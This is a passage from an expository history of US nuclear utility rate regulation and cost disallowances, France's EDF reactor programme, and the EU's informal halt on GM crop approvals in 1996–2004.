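Revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base)

Operating costs include fuel and wages, and the utility earns no profit on them. Depreciation spreads repayment of the money invested in a plant over the plant's life. The rate base is the investment that customers have not yet repaid, and the return on it goes to the utility's lenders and shareholders.

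Suppose a reactor costs $1 billion, is expected to last 30 years and earns the utility a 12% annual return. In the first year, customers owe $33 million for depreciation and $120 million for the utility's return, plus running costs. The $120 million shrinks in later years as customers repay the investment.

A disallowance can remove both payments or only the return. Removing only the return costs the owners nearly three-quarters of the plant's value. The utility still gets its $1 billion back, but over 30 years and without interest. Discounted at 12%, those instalments are worth only about $270 million on the day the plant opens.

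Commissions used two legal tests. In a prudence review, they judged managers' decisions by what the managers knew, or should have known, at the time. Under the "used and useful" test, they considered only whether the plant was serving customers. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1972 on a sensible forecast and cancelled it in 1980 could pass the prudence review but fail the "used and useful" test, because the reactor never served anyone. A reactor that customers needed could pass the "used and useful" test even if bad management had made part of its cost imprudent.

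Baumol and Sidak write in *The Pig in the Python Revisited* that regulators relied on the old "used and useful" test more often towards the end of the century, as interest groups organised against new nuclear plants.

### Charging for unfinished plants

A plant normally entered the rate base only when it started running. Until then, the utility added the interest on its spending to the plant's recorded cost. This interest appeared as profit in the utility's accounts, though customers had not yet paid any of it.

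In the 1970s, utilities short of cash asked to charge customers a return on plants still under construction. A reactor with an overnight cost of $1 billion, built over six years at 12% interest, would enter the rate base at $1 billion if customers paid the interest as it fell due, but at about $1.46 billion if they paid nothing until it opened.

The figure is lower only because customers have already paid the interest, so the reactor is no cheaper. Collecting interest before the plant opens also shifts costs between customers. Someone who moves away before then has paid for electricity that others will use, and if the utility cancels the plant, customers get nothing for their money. But the utility borrows less and is less likely to run out of money during construction.

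Charges for reactor construction decided New Hampshire's 1978 election for governor. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which owned a little over a third of the Seabrook plant, had begun charging customers for the plant's construction. Governor Meldrim Thomson vetoed a ban on such charges that year. Hugh Gallen campaigned against the charges and defeated him in November, and the ban became law in 1979.

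The company then had to borrow to pay for construction and for the interest on its earlier debt. The first reactor was finished in 1986, but the company still could not charge for it because Seabrook had no operating licence. It asked for an emergency price rise, but in January 1988 the state's supreme court ruled that the ban made no exception for emergencies. Two days later the company filed for bankruptcy, the first large private electric utility to do so since the Depression.

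The ban deprived the company of income during Seabrook's licensing delays, though it had not caused them. Customers still ended up paying more, because the state agreed to rescue the company by letting prices rise 5.5% a year for seven years, or about 45% in all. Northeast Utilities of Connecticut took the company over in 1992. South Carolina, by contrast, later let utilities charge for reactors in advance.

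### The Wolf Creek decision

Because the Wolf Creek plant opened, its owners could ask to recover its cost. The Kansas Supreme Court's decision in *Kansas Gas & Electric Co. v. Kansas Corporation Comm'n* (1986) describes how the state commission handled the request. In 1973 the owners expected the plant to cost about $525 million. It cost about $3 billion and started up in September 1985, more than four years late.

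In 1984, with forecasts that electricity bills would rise by 40% to 110%, the Kansas legislature gave the commission more specific powers over reactor costs. Under the new law, any spending above twice the original estimate was presumed imprudent unless the evidence showed otherwise. The commission could also deny a return on capacity that customers did not need.

The commission heard more than 160 technical witnesses, and the transcript filled 17,830 pages. Its decision, issued the month the reactor started up, had three steps.

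The commission first examined how Wolf Creek's owners had managed construction. The owners' experts praised the work, but the commission staff's experts found serious inefficiency. The owners compared Wolf Creek with other reactors of the period, a comparison the commission considered incomplete and misleading. It disallowed $183 million, about 10% of the construction cost, mostly for avoidable delays. Most of the rest was for excessive working hours.

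The commission next asked how much of the capacity customers needed. It forecast peak demand for 1990, which gave the owners credit for five years of growth, and added a 20% reserve. On that basis, Kansas Gas and Electric had 327 megawatts of excess capacity and its partner, Kansas City Power & Light, had 314. The commission included two old units that Kansas City Power & Light had retired in 1984, because it thought the company could bring them back into service. It denied the two companies a return on $944 million of Wolf Creek's cost.

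Finally, it compared Wolf Creek with a coal plant and found the reactor an extraordinarily expensive source of capacity, even allowing for its lower running costs. It denied a return on another $266 million.

| Finding | Amount | Recovery of the money | Return on the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprudent construction | $183 million | No | No |
| Capacity not yet needed | $944 million | Yes, through depreciation | Only if demand grew enough |
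| Too expensive compared with coal | $266 million | Yes, through depreciation | Only if the plant's relative value rose |

If $183 million was 10% of the cost, the three deductions together came to about three-quarters of it. The smallest deduction was for mismanagement. The largest was for an investment that had looked reasonable when electricity demand in Kansas was growing by 7% a year.

The owners appealed and lost. The court said it might have decided the prudence question differently, but held that enough evidence supported the commission's decision. A dissent in *Kansas Gas and Electric Co. v. Kansas Corporation Commn* accused the commission of disregarding almost everyone except current customers, 475 of whom had testified.

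A customer-owned cooperative held the remaining 6% of the plant. It had bought its share in 1981 without investigating the overruns, so the commission held it responsible for imprudent spending both before and after the purchase and disallowed about $23 million. The commission allowed the cooperative a full return on surplus capacity because it had no separate shareholders to share the loss with its customers.

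Kansas City Power & Light also served customers in Missouri, where it asked for an increase of about 52%. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *Report and Order* (1986) shows how specific a prudence finding could be. The commission's staff proposed deducting about $2.1 million because the builders had failed to detect and report faulty welding in time. The company did not dispute those failures, and the commission accepted the deduction.

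### Bigger losses elsewhere

Other utilities lost more. In 1985 New York's commission found that $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost was imprudent. A settlement the following year limited what customers would pay for another New York reactor, Nine Mile Point 2, and left its owners with a loss of roughly $2 billion. In California, the commission's consumer advocates wanted to disallow $4.4 billion of the cost of the two Diablo Canyon reactors. In 1988 the owner instead agreed to a price for each kilowatt-hour the plant produced, so its shareholders would lose money if the reactors ran badly. Nationwide, disallowances had passed $10 billion by the early 1990s.

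Commissions also had to decide who would pay for reactors that utilities never finished. According to *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry*, the accounting method a commission chose determined how shareholders, customers and taxpayers shared the losses.

### Duquesne v. Barasch

One dispute over recovering reactor costs reached the US Supreme Court in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). In 1967 Duquesne Light and four other utilities had agreed to build seven large reactors, and in 1980 they cancelled four of them. Pennsylvania's utility commission found that the decisions to start and cancel the reactors had been prudent at every stage. It let Duquesne recover the $35 million it had spent on them in ten yearly instalments, but without a return on the money.

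About a month before the commission finished the case, the legislature passed a law that kept the cost of a plant out of electricity prices until the plant was in use. The state's consumer advocate argued that the law also ruled out the instalments, and Pennsylvania's highest court agreed. Duquesne and a second utility complained that the state had taken their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

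The US Supreme Court rejected the utilities' complaint in January 1989. It held that the Constitution protects a utility from prices that are unreasonably low overall but doesn't guarantee payment for each investment. The state commission still allowed Duquesne a 16.14% return on its shareholders' investment, and the cancelled reactors amounted to only 1.9% of its rate base. At the hearing, the utilities' lawyer had agreed that they did not need to be paid for these reactors if the overall return was high enough.

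In the same ruling, the Court warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between rate-setting methods, so that investors sometimes bore the cost of bad investments and at other times were denied the gains from good ones. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by two colleagues, wrote separately that courts might have to count all prudent investment when judging whether a utility's overall return was fair.

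Pennsylvania's legislature reversed its position in 1985 and authorised the commission to let utilities recover prudent spending on cancelled plants, but this was too late for Duquesne. A lawyer for the Consumer Federation of America told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the ruling could still spare customers the full cost of the idle reactors on Long Island and in New Hampshire.

### Why a possible disallowance discourages investment

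In the 1960s a larger rate base could make a utility's shareholders richer. The cost of capital is the minimum return investors will accept, which is what they could expect from other investments of similar risk. If it was 10% and a commission allowed a 12% return, each additional dollar spent on a reactor was worth more than a dollar to shareholders.

If the allowed return only equals the cost of capital, the best a utility can do is break even. Let p be the chance of a disallowance and L the share of the plant's value that the owners would then lose. On average, each dollar invested is worth

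Expected value = 1 − pL

A $1 billion reactor with a 30% chance of losing 25% of its value has an expected loss of 7.5%, or $75 million. It is therefore worth $925 million to shareholders when the board approves it, so a board acting in their interest should not order it.

In *The Duquesne Opinion*, the economic consultants Kolbe and Tye (1991) consider what regulators would have to pay investors to accept the risk of a disallowance. In their example, a 20% chance of a disallowance reduces a plant's expected value to 87% of its cost, which implies that a penalised plant is worth, on average, only about 35% of its cost.

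A commission could compensate investors by paying more for the plants that escape a disallowance. For investors to break even on average, such a plant must be worth

Required value = 1 + pL / (1 − p)

To offset a 30% chance of a 25% loss, customers would have to pay about 1.11 times the cost of a reactor whose construction had gone well. With the heavier losses in Kolbe and Tye's example, they would have to pay about 1.16 times the cost if the chance of a disallowance is 20%, and more than one and a half times if it is 50%. The Kansas commission seems very unlikely to have approved such charges in front of several hundred angry customers.

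Kolbe and Tye also criticised how the Supreme Court measured Duquesne's loss. The Court noted that losing the instalments would reduce Duquesne's yearly revenue by only 0.4%, but the reduction would recur in each of ten years. Kolbe and Tye thought that states could impose a series of losses that each looked slight without courts stopping them, and that investors would come to expect such losses.

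The calculation treats disallowances as bad luck, which is more accurate for some than for others. A competent utility can reduce its chance of failing a prudence review by supervising its contractors properly, so the penalty gives it a reason to build well. It has much less control over whether demand will justify the plant ten years later. Better supervision at Wolf Creek might have saved the owners most of the $183 million, but it would not have raised demand enough to use the surplus capacity.

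### Consumer protection or a broken bargain

The argument for disallowances is that utilities were monopolies. A company in a competitive market has to absorb the cost of its own mistakes because customers can buy elsewhere. Electricity customers had no other supplier, and a utility sure of recovering every dollar had little reason to control its spending. The huge differences in cost between similar reactors suggest that some managers could have controlled costs much better.

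The utilities replied that the bargain had always been that a state limited their profits in good years and required them to serve everyone, and in return let them recover what they had prudently spent. Critics of the disallowances say that regulators abandoned this bargain once the money was spent and the utilities could no longer withdraw it. The timing gives this complaint some support, since Kansas passed its law when Wolf Creek had been under construction for seven years, and Pennsylvania passed its law two years after Duquesne had cancelled its reactors.

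Both descriptions fit part of the record. Most of the prudence findings at Wolf Creek concerned delays and wasted work, which regulators had long been entitled to examine. The deductions for surplus capacity are harder to defend as a response to mismanagement, but customers had not caused the surplus either. The Kansas commission said openly that it was dividing the resulting loss between owners and customers.

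Lyon and Mayo (2005), in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, tested whether regulators had acted opportunistically, meaning that they took advantage of investments the owners could no longer undo. The study compared the later investment of utilities that had suffered disallowances in the 1980s with that of others under the same state commission. Well-run utilities had little reason to fear a commission that disallowed costs only to punish bad management. But if the commission was acting opportunistically, every utility in the state should have expected the same treatment and invested less.

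Lyon and Mayo found little evidence of opportunism by regulators. Their result suggests that commissions were penalising particular companies, and it counts against the idea that disallowances frightened every utility in a state into cutting back. It doesn't show how a utility's board would have reacted to a proposal for a new reactor, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors before most of the disallowances began.

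United Engineers and Constructors' *Prudence issues affecting the US electric utility industry*, a report for the Department of Energy, took the opposite view, arguing that disallowances had discouraged orders for large coal plants as well as reactors and had contributed to the absence of reactor orders since 1978. But Kolbe and Tye themselves think investors had earlier considered a disallowance too unlikely to matter. The effect is more plausible for the late 1980s, when any board considering a reactor knew what had happened to the owners of Shoreham and Seabrook.

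When power companies began building on a large scale again, they mostly chose gas. Between 1992 and 2005 they added about 270,000 megawatts of gas-fired capacity and only 14,000 megawatts of coal and nuclear capacity combined, according to the World Nuclear Association, which attributes the choice to the lower investment risk of gas. A gas plant is cheap and quick to build, so its owner has less to lose if demand falls or a regulator refuses to let it recover its costs. But the fuel was also cheap for much of the period, and utilities might have preferred gas even if every commission had let them recover the full cost of their reactors.

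## Why France kept building reactors, 1974–1999

In France, a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), owned the reactors and the government itself approved its prices, so disallowances were not a threat. Between the early 1970s and 1999, EDF built 58 pressurised-water reactors, the type Westinghouse sold in the United States. It ordered 52 of them from 1974 onwards, while US orders collapsed.

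The first reactors in the French programme closely followed American ones. In the 1960s France had developed its own gas-cooled design, which the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state's nuclear research agency, wanted to keep. EDF preferred the larger American reactors and got its way in 1970. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler 2009) reports that the French built under a Westinghouse licence and modelled their reactors on Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, and later on North Anna in Virginia.

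### The Messmer plan

After the oil embargo of late 1973, US utilities began to give up reactors. France, which imported about three-quarters of its energy, responded by ordering more. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a plan to order about 13 gigawatts of nuclear capacity within two years, equivalent to 14 standard 900-megawatt reactors. EDF then ordered five or six reactors a year for the rest of the decade.

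France's energy officials had agreed on a large programme before the embargo. They planned it in the PEON commission, an advisory body that brought together EDF, the CEA and the other organisations involved. The commission made the main choices and the government then endorsed them. Many of these officials had attended the same elite engineering schools and moved between the ministry, EDF and the CEA.

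French forecasts of electricity demand were as poor as those of the US utilities. In 1973 the PEON commission expected France to use 400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and 750 in 2000, but France used 300 and 430.

### One buyer and one builder

While many US utilities bought a single reactor, EDF bought dozens and employed thousands of engineers, who managed the construction sites themselves. It first ordered from two competing suppliers, but by 1976 it had dropped the General Electric design and was buying only Westinghouse-type reactors from one French company, Framatome.

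EDF ordered its reactors in series of nearly identical plants. Its head, Marcel Boiteux, recalled telling engineers who proposed an improvement that "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing." EDF therefore avoided many of the changes to half-built plants that were so expensive in the United States.

The safety regulators also forced few such changes. They were part of the Ministry of Industry or under the CEA's control, and Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which they acted against the government, EDF or the CEA. Stable rules helped EDF build quickly, but the state that set them also owned and promoted the reactors.

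The state also backed EDF's borrowing. EDF's debt passed 100 billion francs around 1980, was almost twice its yearly revenue in the early 1980s, and reached about 230 billion francs by the end of the decade. Unlike the Washington Public Power Supply System, EDF could keep borrowing. France had no independent energy regulator until 2000, so no separate body could stop EDF from charging customers for surplus plants. The public still carried the risk, as customers and as owners of the company.

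### What opponents could do

French opponents were no less determined than American ones. On 31 July 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on Creys-Malville, near Lyon, where EDF and foreign partners were building Superphénix, a reactor designed to produce more plutonium fuel than it used. Police fired grenades, one of which killed a demonstrator, Vital Michalon. Construction continued, and the protests weakened after such clashes as people came to believe that nothing would change the policy.

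Dorothy Nelkin of Cornell University, writing in *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* (Resources), judged the French protests to be as widespread and intense as those in neighbouring countries. But opponents had no way to influence the programme through the courts, political parties or local governments.

Before building a plant, EDF had to go through a public inquiry. Residents could object, but the inquiry commission could only give advice. The government could then declare the project of public utility, which allowed EDF to take the land it needed. EDF also needed a government decree for the plant and, from 1977, a building permit.

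Opponents could challenge those three decisions in the administrative courts. Henry (1983), in *Le rôle du contrôle juridictionnel comme technique de participation*, found that people and associations could bring a case fairly easily. The legal test also seemed to suit opponents, because since 1971 the courts had been able to reject a project if its costs and its harm to property or society were excessive compared with its benefits.

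Two local courts suspended building permits, for Flamanville in Normandy in April 1978 and for Belleville on the Loire a year later. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, soon overruled them, and the suspensions seem to have had little effect on EDF's work. In May 1979 the Conseil d'État also approved Superphénix, reasoning that new ways of generating electricity were necessary because France needed more energy than it could produce. Henry points out that once judges accept a project as necessary, hardly any disadvantage can outweigh it. By 1983 French courts had never overturned the government's nuclear choices.

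French opponents had fewer legal means of challenging reactors than US intervenors. *A French View of Vermont Yankee*, a comparison of the two legal systems, explains that France regulated nuclear power through government texts rather than statutes and had no equivalent of the US Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must make decisions.

Opponents won their best-known victory at Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany, where EDF planned four reactors totaling 5,200 megawatts. The six-week inquiry opened in January 1980. Contretemps, a French journal, describes residents blocking roads and throwing stones and paint at the police. Hundreds of them gathered every evening as the officers left the village. The inquiry commission still supported the plant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Plans for French nuclear plant stir local tempers*.

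The inquiry had not stopped the project, but François Mitterrand's government did so within weeks of his election as president in May 1981. *Mururoa suspended* (The Press, 1981) linked the decision to the Socialists' promise not to make France completely dependent on nuclear energy. The government also suspended a plant at Le Pellerin, on the Loire estuary. *La centrale nucléaire du Carnet*, a history of that plant, records that the project moved 15 kilometres downstream and ended only in 1997.

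These victories had little effect on the national programme. Mitterrand had campaigned for a pause in new orders, a national debate and a referendum. The debate took place in parliament and lasted two days, and the referendum never happened. By then EDF had more reactors on order than it needed, so it could give up a contested site more easily than in 1974.

### Faster construction

French reactors took an average of 76 months from the start of construction to their first connection to the grid. A US sample compiled by Koomey and Hultman averaged 108 months. More than 70% of the French reactors took less than seven years, compared with fewer than 35% of the US ones.

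If both countries had paid 12% interest, financing would have added about 50% to the overnight cost of a French reactor built in 76 months and about 80% to that of a US reactor built in 108 months. The gap in construction time was wider for plants begun in the early 1970s. French reactors in the first two series took a little over five years, while US reactors with permits from 1971 to 1974 took about ten years from permit to operation. Some of the US delay came from changes made after the Three Mile Island accident, which happened too late to affect the earliest French plants much.

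Later French reactors took longer to build. The government cut back orders in the 1980s, and EDF stretched out the remaining work to preserve jobs and skills. The last series, the N4, took an average of 126 months, longer than the US average. It was also the first entirely French design, and its new digital control system caused serious trouble.

### How much did French reactors cost?

EDF kept the cost of individual reactors secret during the programme, but a government report in 2000 gave the company's total spending for each year. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler 2010) used these totals to estimate what each reactor had cost. It spread each year's spending over the reactors then under construction, assuming a typical pattern of spending from start to finish. After adjusting for inflation, Grubler found that the cost per kilowatt had more than tripled between the first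 and last generations of reactors.

In 2012 the Cour des comptes, the state audit office, published the actual construction costs of all 58 reactors, grouped in pairs. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) used these accounts in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* and found that inflation-adjusted costs had risen by a factor of only 1.5 between the first and last units, compared with about 7 in the United States.

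The table combines figures from Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012) with averages of the audited costs listed in Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012). Both cost columns show inflation-adjusted costs per unit of capacity, with the first series set at 100.

| Series and size | Reactors | Average build time (months) | Grubler's cost estimate | Audited cost |
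|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0, 900 MW | 6 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| CP1, 900 MW | 18 | 65 | 112 | 122 |
| CP2, 900 MW | 10 | 67 | 133 | 129 |
| P4, 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 | 141 | 146 |
| P'4, 1,300 MW | 12 | 90 | 171 | 140 |
| N4, 1,500 MW | 4 | 126 | 224–271 | 165 |

The two sets of figures agree quite well for the first 42 reactors but differ for the last 16. The audited accounts are better evidence, because Grubler had to infer the cost of each reactor from yearly totals. But the factor of 1.5 depends on comparing Fessenheim, the first plant, with Civaux. Chooz, the other N4 plant, cost nearly twice as much per megawatt as Fessenheim.

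Both studies found that costs rose even though one experienced company was building standard designs. They differ more on the reasons. Grubler blames the changes between series, which came about because EDF wanted larger reactors, the manufacturers wanted French components and the CEA wanted a French design. He attributes little of the increase to better safety features. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that reactors with better safety records had cost more, so safety may have contributed to the higher costs.

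Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that EDF learned to build more cheaply when it repeated a design. Each earlier reactor of the same type reduced the cost of the next by about 0.6%, but larger reactors cost more per megawatt. These estimates rest on just 29 pairs of reactors. Reactor size, build time and EDF's total experience all increased together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects, a problem the US cost studies also had. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque got clear results only after combining the related variables into a few composite ones.

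### The end of French orders

France stopped ordering reactors too, about ten years after the United States. In 1982 and 1983 Mitterrand's government cut a planned batch of nine reactors to six. An internal review concluded that the country needed no more reactors to meet demand, but that a few more orders would keep the industry alive. Orders fell to about two a year, and after 1986 EDF ordered only two more reactors of the N4 series.

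EDF, the only buyer of reactors in France, stopped ordering them because it already had more than it needed. It exported about a fifth of its nuclear electricity and encouraged electric heating, which builders installed in two-thirds of new homes. Because reactors supplied so much of France's power, EDF also had to run many of them at reduced power when demand was low. Grubler calls the end of orders a de facto moratorium, though nobody was holding up applications.

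In December 2007 EDF began building Flamanville 3, its first reactor of a new, larger design, the EPR. *French Lessons* (2025), by the US technology think tank ITIF, reports that EDF expected it to take 54 months and cost €3.2 billion. The reactor began supplying the grid in December 2024, after 17 years, and cost more than €23 billion, about seven times the estimate before allowing for inflation. In September 2026 EDF shut it down for almost a year to inspect it fully and replace the lid of the reactor vessel, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026).

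The state still controlled EDF, and EDF still ran the construction of Flamanville 3, so public ownership and central control could not guarantee a cheap reactor. But other conditions had changed, since this was a single plant of an untried design and French companies had not started building a reactor in France since the early 1990s. France had also created an independent safety authority in 2006. It stopped work at the site for a few weeks in 2008 over the quality of concrete, welding and steelwork, but this explains very little of the 12-year delay.

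EDF now plans to build six reactors of a simplified design, the EPR2, again as a series. Their estimated cost has risen from €51.7 billion to €72.8 billion before construction has begun. Deye expected a final investment decision by the end of 2026 (*EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*, 2026). In November the Cour des comptes warned that EDF could have difficulty paying for the reactors if electricity prices stay low, even with a subsidised state loan (World Nuclear News, *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns*, 2026).

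### Which explanations of the US halt survive

In France, EDF built dozens of reactors from American designs in five or six years each, so it is hard to argue that reactors of this type were simply too difficult to build in the 1970s. EDF's costs also rose, though far less than costs in the United States, and it kept ordering. Rising costs therefore can't completely explain why US orders stopped.

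The accident at Three Mile Island also looks less decisive. In a French poll taken afterwards, more than 75% of people thought a similar accident could happen in France and that the authorities would hide the truth about it. Even so, 45% wanted the nuclear programme to continue and 37% opposed it, a slightly better result for the programme than before the accident. EDF also kept building reactors after an accident in France itself. In 1980, according to ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, the metal cladding on several fuel elements melted at Saint-Laurent, on the Loire.

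Lower demand remains a strong explanation for why reactor orders stopped, but it took effect much faster in the United States. Dozens of utilities there had to raise money on their own credit, and they began cancelling and deferring reactors within a year of the oil embargo. EDF's planners had overestimated demand just as badly, but state backing allowed them to keep ordering for another eight years. EDF got its reactors but also ended up with a large debt and a surplus of electricity.

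The comparison does not rule out most of the institutional explanations for the halt in US orders: changing safety rules, contested hearings, small inexperienced buyers, nervous lenders and state commissions that might refuse to pay. France avoided nearly all of these problems at once, so its success cannot show which mattered most. France also had much less coal and gas than the United States, where a utility that gave up a reactor could usually build a coal plant.

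West Germany offers some evidence that the courts mattered. Like France, it had its own reactor industry, a government that promoted nuclear power and a heavy dependence on imported energy, which made up 58% of its supply. But German judges examined the safety evidence themselves and imposed what Nelkin calls a de facto moratorium until the country had a solution for nuclear waste. Germany also had plenty of coal, which made it easier to wait.

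## How the EU stopped approving GM crops, 1996–2004

The EU approved GM products fairly regularly until October 1998. Approvals then stopped without a court ruling, law or formal vote. In West Germany twenty years earlier, by contrast, judges had held up reactors by ruling on their safety.

### Early approvals and the maize vote of 1996

FoodNavigator's *EU* (2005) counts 18 GM products that the EU approved between October 1991 and October 1998. The US Trade Representative's *Timeline for WTO Case on Biotechnology* (2006) counts nine crops, probably because the longer list includes products such as vaccines and carnations.

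In 1993 the Commission set out to loosen the 1990 directive on GM organisms and make approvals easier, because it thought that strict safety rules put European companies at a disadvantage against American and Japanese ones. The plan ended in a stricter law, as von Homeyer traces in *The Revision of the Direction on the Deliberate Release*.

Governments disagreed about GM crops from the start. By 1995, at least one member state had objected to every application that reached the Commission. Many of the arguments were about what the directive meant by "adverse effects". When France recommended an insect-resistant crop, other governments objected that insects would become resistant to a natural toxin that farmers could use instead of chemical pesticides. According to Times Higher Education, supporters replied that the directive covered only the plant's direct effects.

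A few objecting countries could not stop an approval. From 1995 the EU's 15 member states had 87 votes, ranging from ten for each of the four largest countries to two for Luxembourg. A qualified majority was 62 votes, so 26 votes could block one. Only Denmark, Greece and Austria opposed GM crops consistently throughout the 1990s, and together they had 12 votes.

In 1996 many more governments objected to Bt176, an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which soon became part of Novartis. The maize also carried an antibiotic-resistance gene, which critics feared bacteria might pick up. France had received the application and supported it. In April seven governments voted against it or abstained, and the committee of national representatives did not reach a qualified majority. The proposal went to the Council, where only France voted in favour.

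The Commission could still approve the maize because the rules made it far harder for governments to reject a proposal than to withhold support from it.

| Stage | What approval required | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of national representatives | 62 of 87 votes | The Commission had to send a proposal to the Council |
| Council | 62 of 87 votes | After three months the Commission had to adopt the proposal itself, unless the ministers had unanimously rejected it |
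| Authority that first received the application | Written consent, which it had to give after a favourable decision | The product could not go on sale |

France's vote was enough to prevent a unanimous rejection. The Commission hesitated to overrule almost every government, so it first consulted its scientific committees on food, animal nutrition and pesticides. All three gave favourable opinions. The Commission decided to approve the maize in December 1996 and formally adopted the decision in January 1997.

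### Beef, soybeans and supermarkets

The maize decision came nine months after the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. Mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but officials had assured the public for years that British beef was safe. People now had reason to doubt similar assurances about GM food.

In the autumn of 1996, ships began bringing Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybeans from the United States to Europe. The EU had approved the soybeans that spring without requiring a label, and American suppliers had mixed them with ordinary ones. Soya goes into many processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid GM ingredients. Greenpeace and other campaign groups protested against the shipments and demanded labels.

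Customers did not always avoid food labelled as GM. From 1996, two British supermarket chains sold clearly labelled tins of GM tomato purée, which cost less than ordinary purée and sold well at first. In 1998 another British chain, Iceland, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and larger competitors followed in 1999. Murphy and Levidow, in *Introduction*, attribute such decisions by large European retailers to widespread public protest. Zeneca, the company behind the tomato, later withdrew its applications for EU approval, according to European Communities (2004), the EU's written defence in the trade dispute.

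The French government changed its position at about the same time. Early in 1997 it said it would allow people to import and sell Bt176 maize but not to grow it, although France had sponsored the application. In November a new left-wing government allowed cultivation for three years, with special monitoring. It also announced it would not authorise GM crops with wild relatives in Europe, such as oilseed rape, until scientists had shown they were safe for the environment and the public had debated them.

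This policy affected the whole EU because companies had applied in France for approval of some of these crops and could not sell them anywhere in the EU without France's final consent. France had to consent once the Commission had approved a crop, but it withheld consent without invoking the safeguard clause.

Britain had also been a strong supporter of GM crops. In October 1998 its government announced a voluntary agreement with producers not to plant herbicide-resistant crops for one year or insect-resistant ones for three. Denmark announced a one-year agreement in November. These agreements covered only planting in each country, so they did not prevent the EU from approving crops.

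### National bans

Austria used the safeguard clause to ban Bt176 maize in February 1997. More than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering that April. Luxembourg and Italy also banned the maize, but Italy lifted its ban after the EU's scientific committees rejected the three countries' arguments.

In November 1997 the Commission asked the committee of national representatives to end the other two bans. Austria, Luxembourg, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and the United Kingdom did not support the proposal. Together they had 27 votes, which left at most 60 in favour, two short of a qualified majority.

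The Council also failed to decide, and in late 1998 the matter returned to the Commission. Von Homeyer writes that the Commission chose not to take Austria and Luxembourg to court because it feared a strong political backlash. In December 1999 the EU's senior environment official said legal action was still unlikely in the near future, Reuters reported (Mann 1999).

Other governments introduced bans of their own. The EU's defence in the trade dispute lists the approved crops affected:

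| Country | Crops restricted |
|---|---|
| Austria | Maize Bt176, MON810 and T25 |
| France | Oilseed rape MS1×RF1 and Topas 19/2 |
| Germany | Maize Bt176 |
| Greece | Oilseed rape Topas 19/2 |
| Italy | Maize Bt11, MON809, MON810 and T25 |
| Luxembourg | Maize Bt176 |

The American Society of International Law counts nine bans, which matches the table if Italy's restrictions count as one. In each case, the Commission and the EU's scientists concluded that the evidence did not justify the ban, but the government kept it. After the freeze on new approvals ended, the Commission tried to lift the bans in the five countries other than Italy, but again failed to get a qualified majority in the committee (Just Food, *EU decision on national GMO bans to be referred to Council*).

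### The June 1999 declarations

By early 1999 governments were asking for stricter checks than the directive required. In December 1998 the environment ministers had agreed to apply parts of the directive's planned revision before it became law, according to CORDIS's *Early action on release of genetically modified organisms*. In May 1999 American researchers reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. The Commission then put new applications on hold, according to The Independent.

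That same month the Greek deputy environment minister wrote to the other governments, proposing that the EU approve no new GM crops until it had revised the directive (Coss (1999)). The environment ministers discussed the proposal in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June. Britain's environment minister, Michael Meacher, told parliament afterwards that the Council's lawyers had confirmed that the ministers could not suspend the directive. The Commission agreed, and Britain refused to support what Meacher called "a moratorium of doubtful legality" (Hansard's *HC Deb 01 July 1999 vol 334 cc236-7W* (1999)).

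Twelve governments instead stated their intentions in two declarations. A Danish parliamentary document, eu.dk's *1999 Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), gives both texts. The first came from the five governments that wanted a suspension until the EU had labelling and tracing rules, and it covered both growing and sale.

Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" instead of calling for a suspension. They said they would not authorise any GM product until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. Applied strictly, this condition could also stop approvals, because no study can rule out every possible harm. But the seven governments left themselves free to decide what evidence was good enough, and they promised to apply the planned labelling and tracing rules only as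 far as the law allowed.

| Position in June 1999 | Countries and votes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend new approvals | France 10, Italy 10, Greece 5, Denmark 3, Luxembourg 2 | 30 |
| Take a precautionary approach | Germany 10, Spain 8, Belgium 5, Netherlands 5, Austria 4, Sweden 4, Finland 3 | 39 |
| Signed neither declaration | United Kingdom 10, Portugal 5, Ireland 3 | 18 |
| **All member states** | | **87** |

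The first five countries had 30 votes, four more than they needed for a blocking minority. Even if every other government supported a new crop, it would get only 57 votes, five short of a qualified majority. If either France or Italy had left the group, the remaining four would have had only 20 votes and would have needed help from governments that had promised only to be cautious.

### Why the Commission's inaction mattered

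A blocking minority could prevent the governments from approving a crop, but it could not reject one. If the five countries blocked a proposal in the committee and again in the Council, the Commission had to adopt it after three months. A rejection had to be unanimous, so even if the seven precautionary governments had joined the five, with 69 votes together, the United Kingdom, Ireland or Portugal could have prevented one by voting in favour of the proposal.

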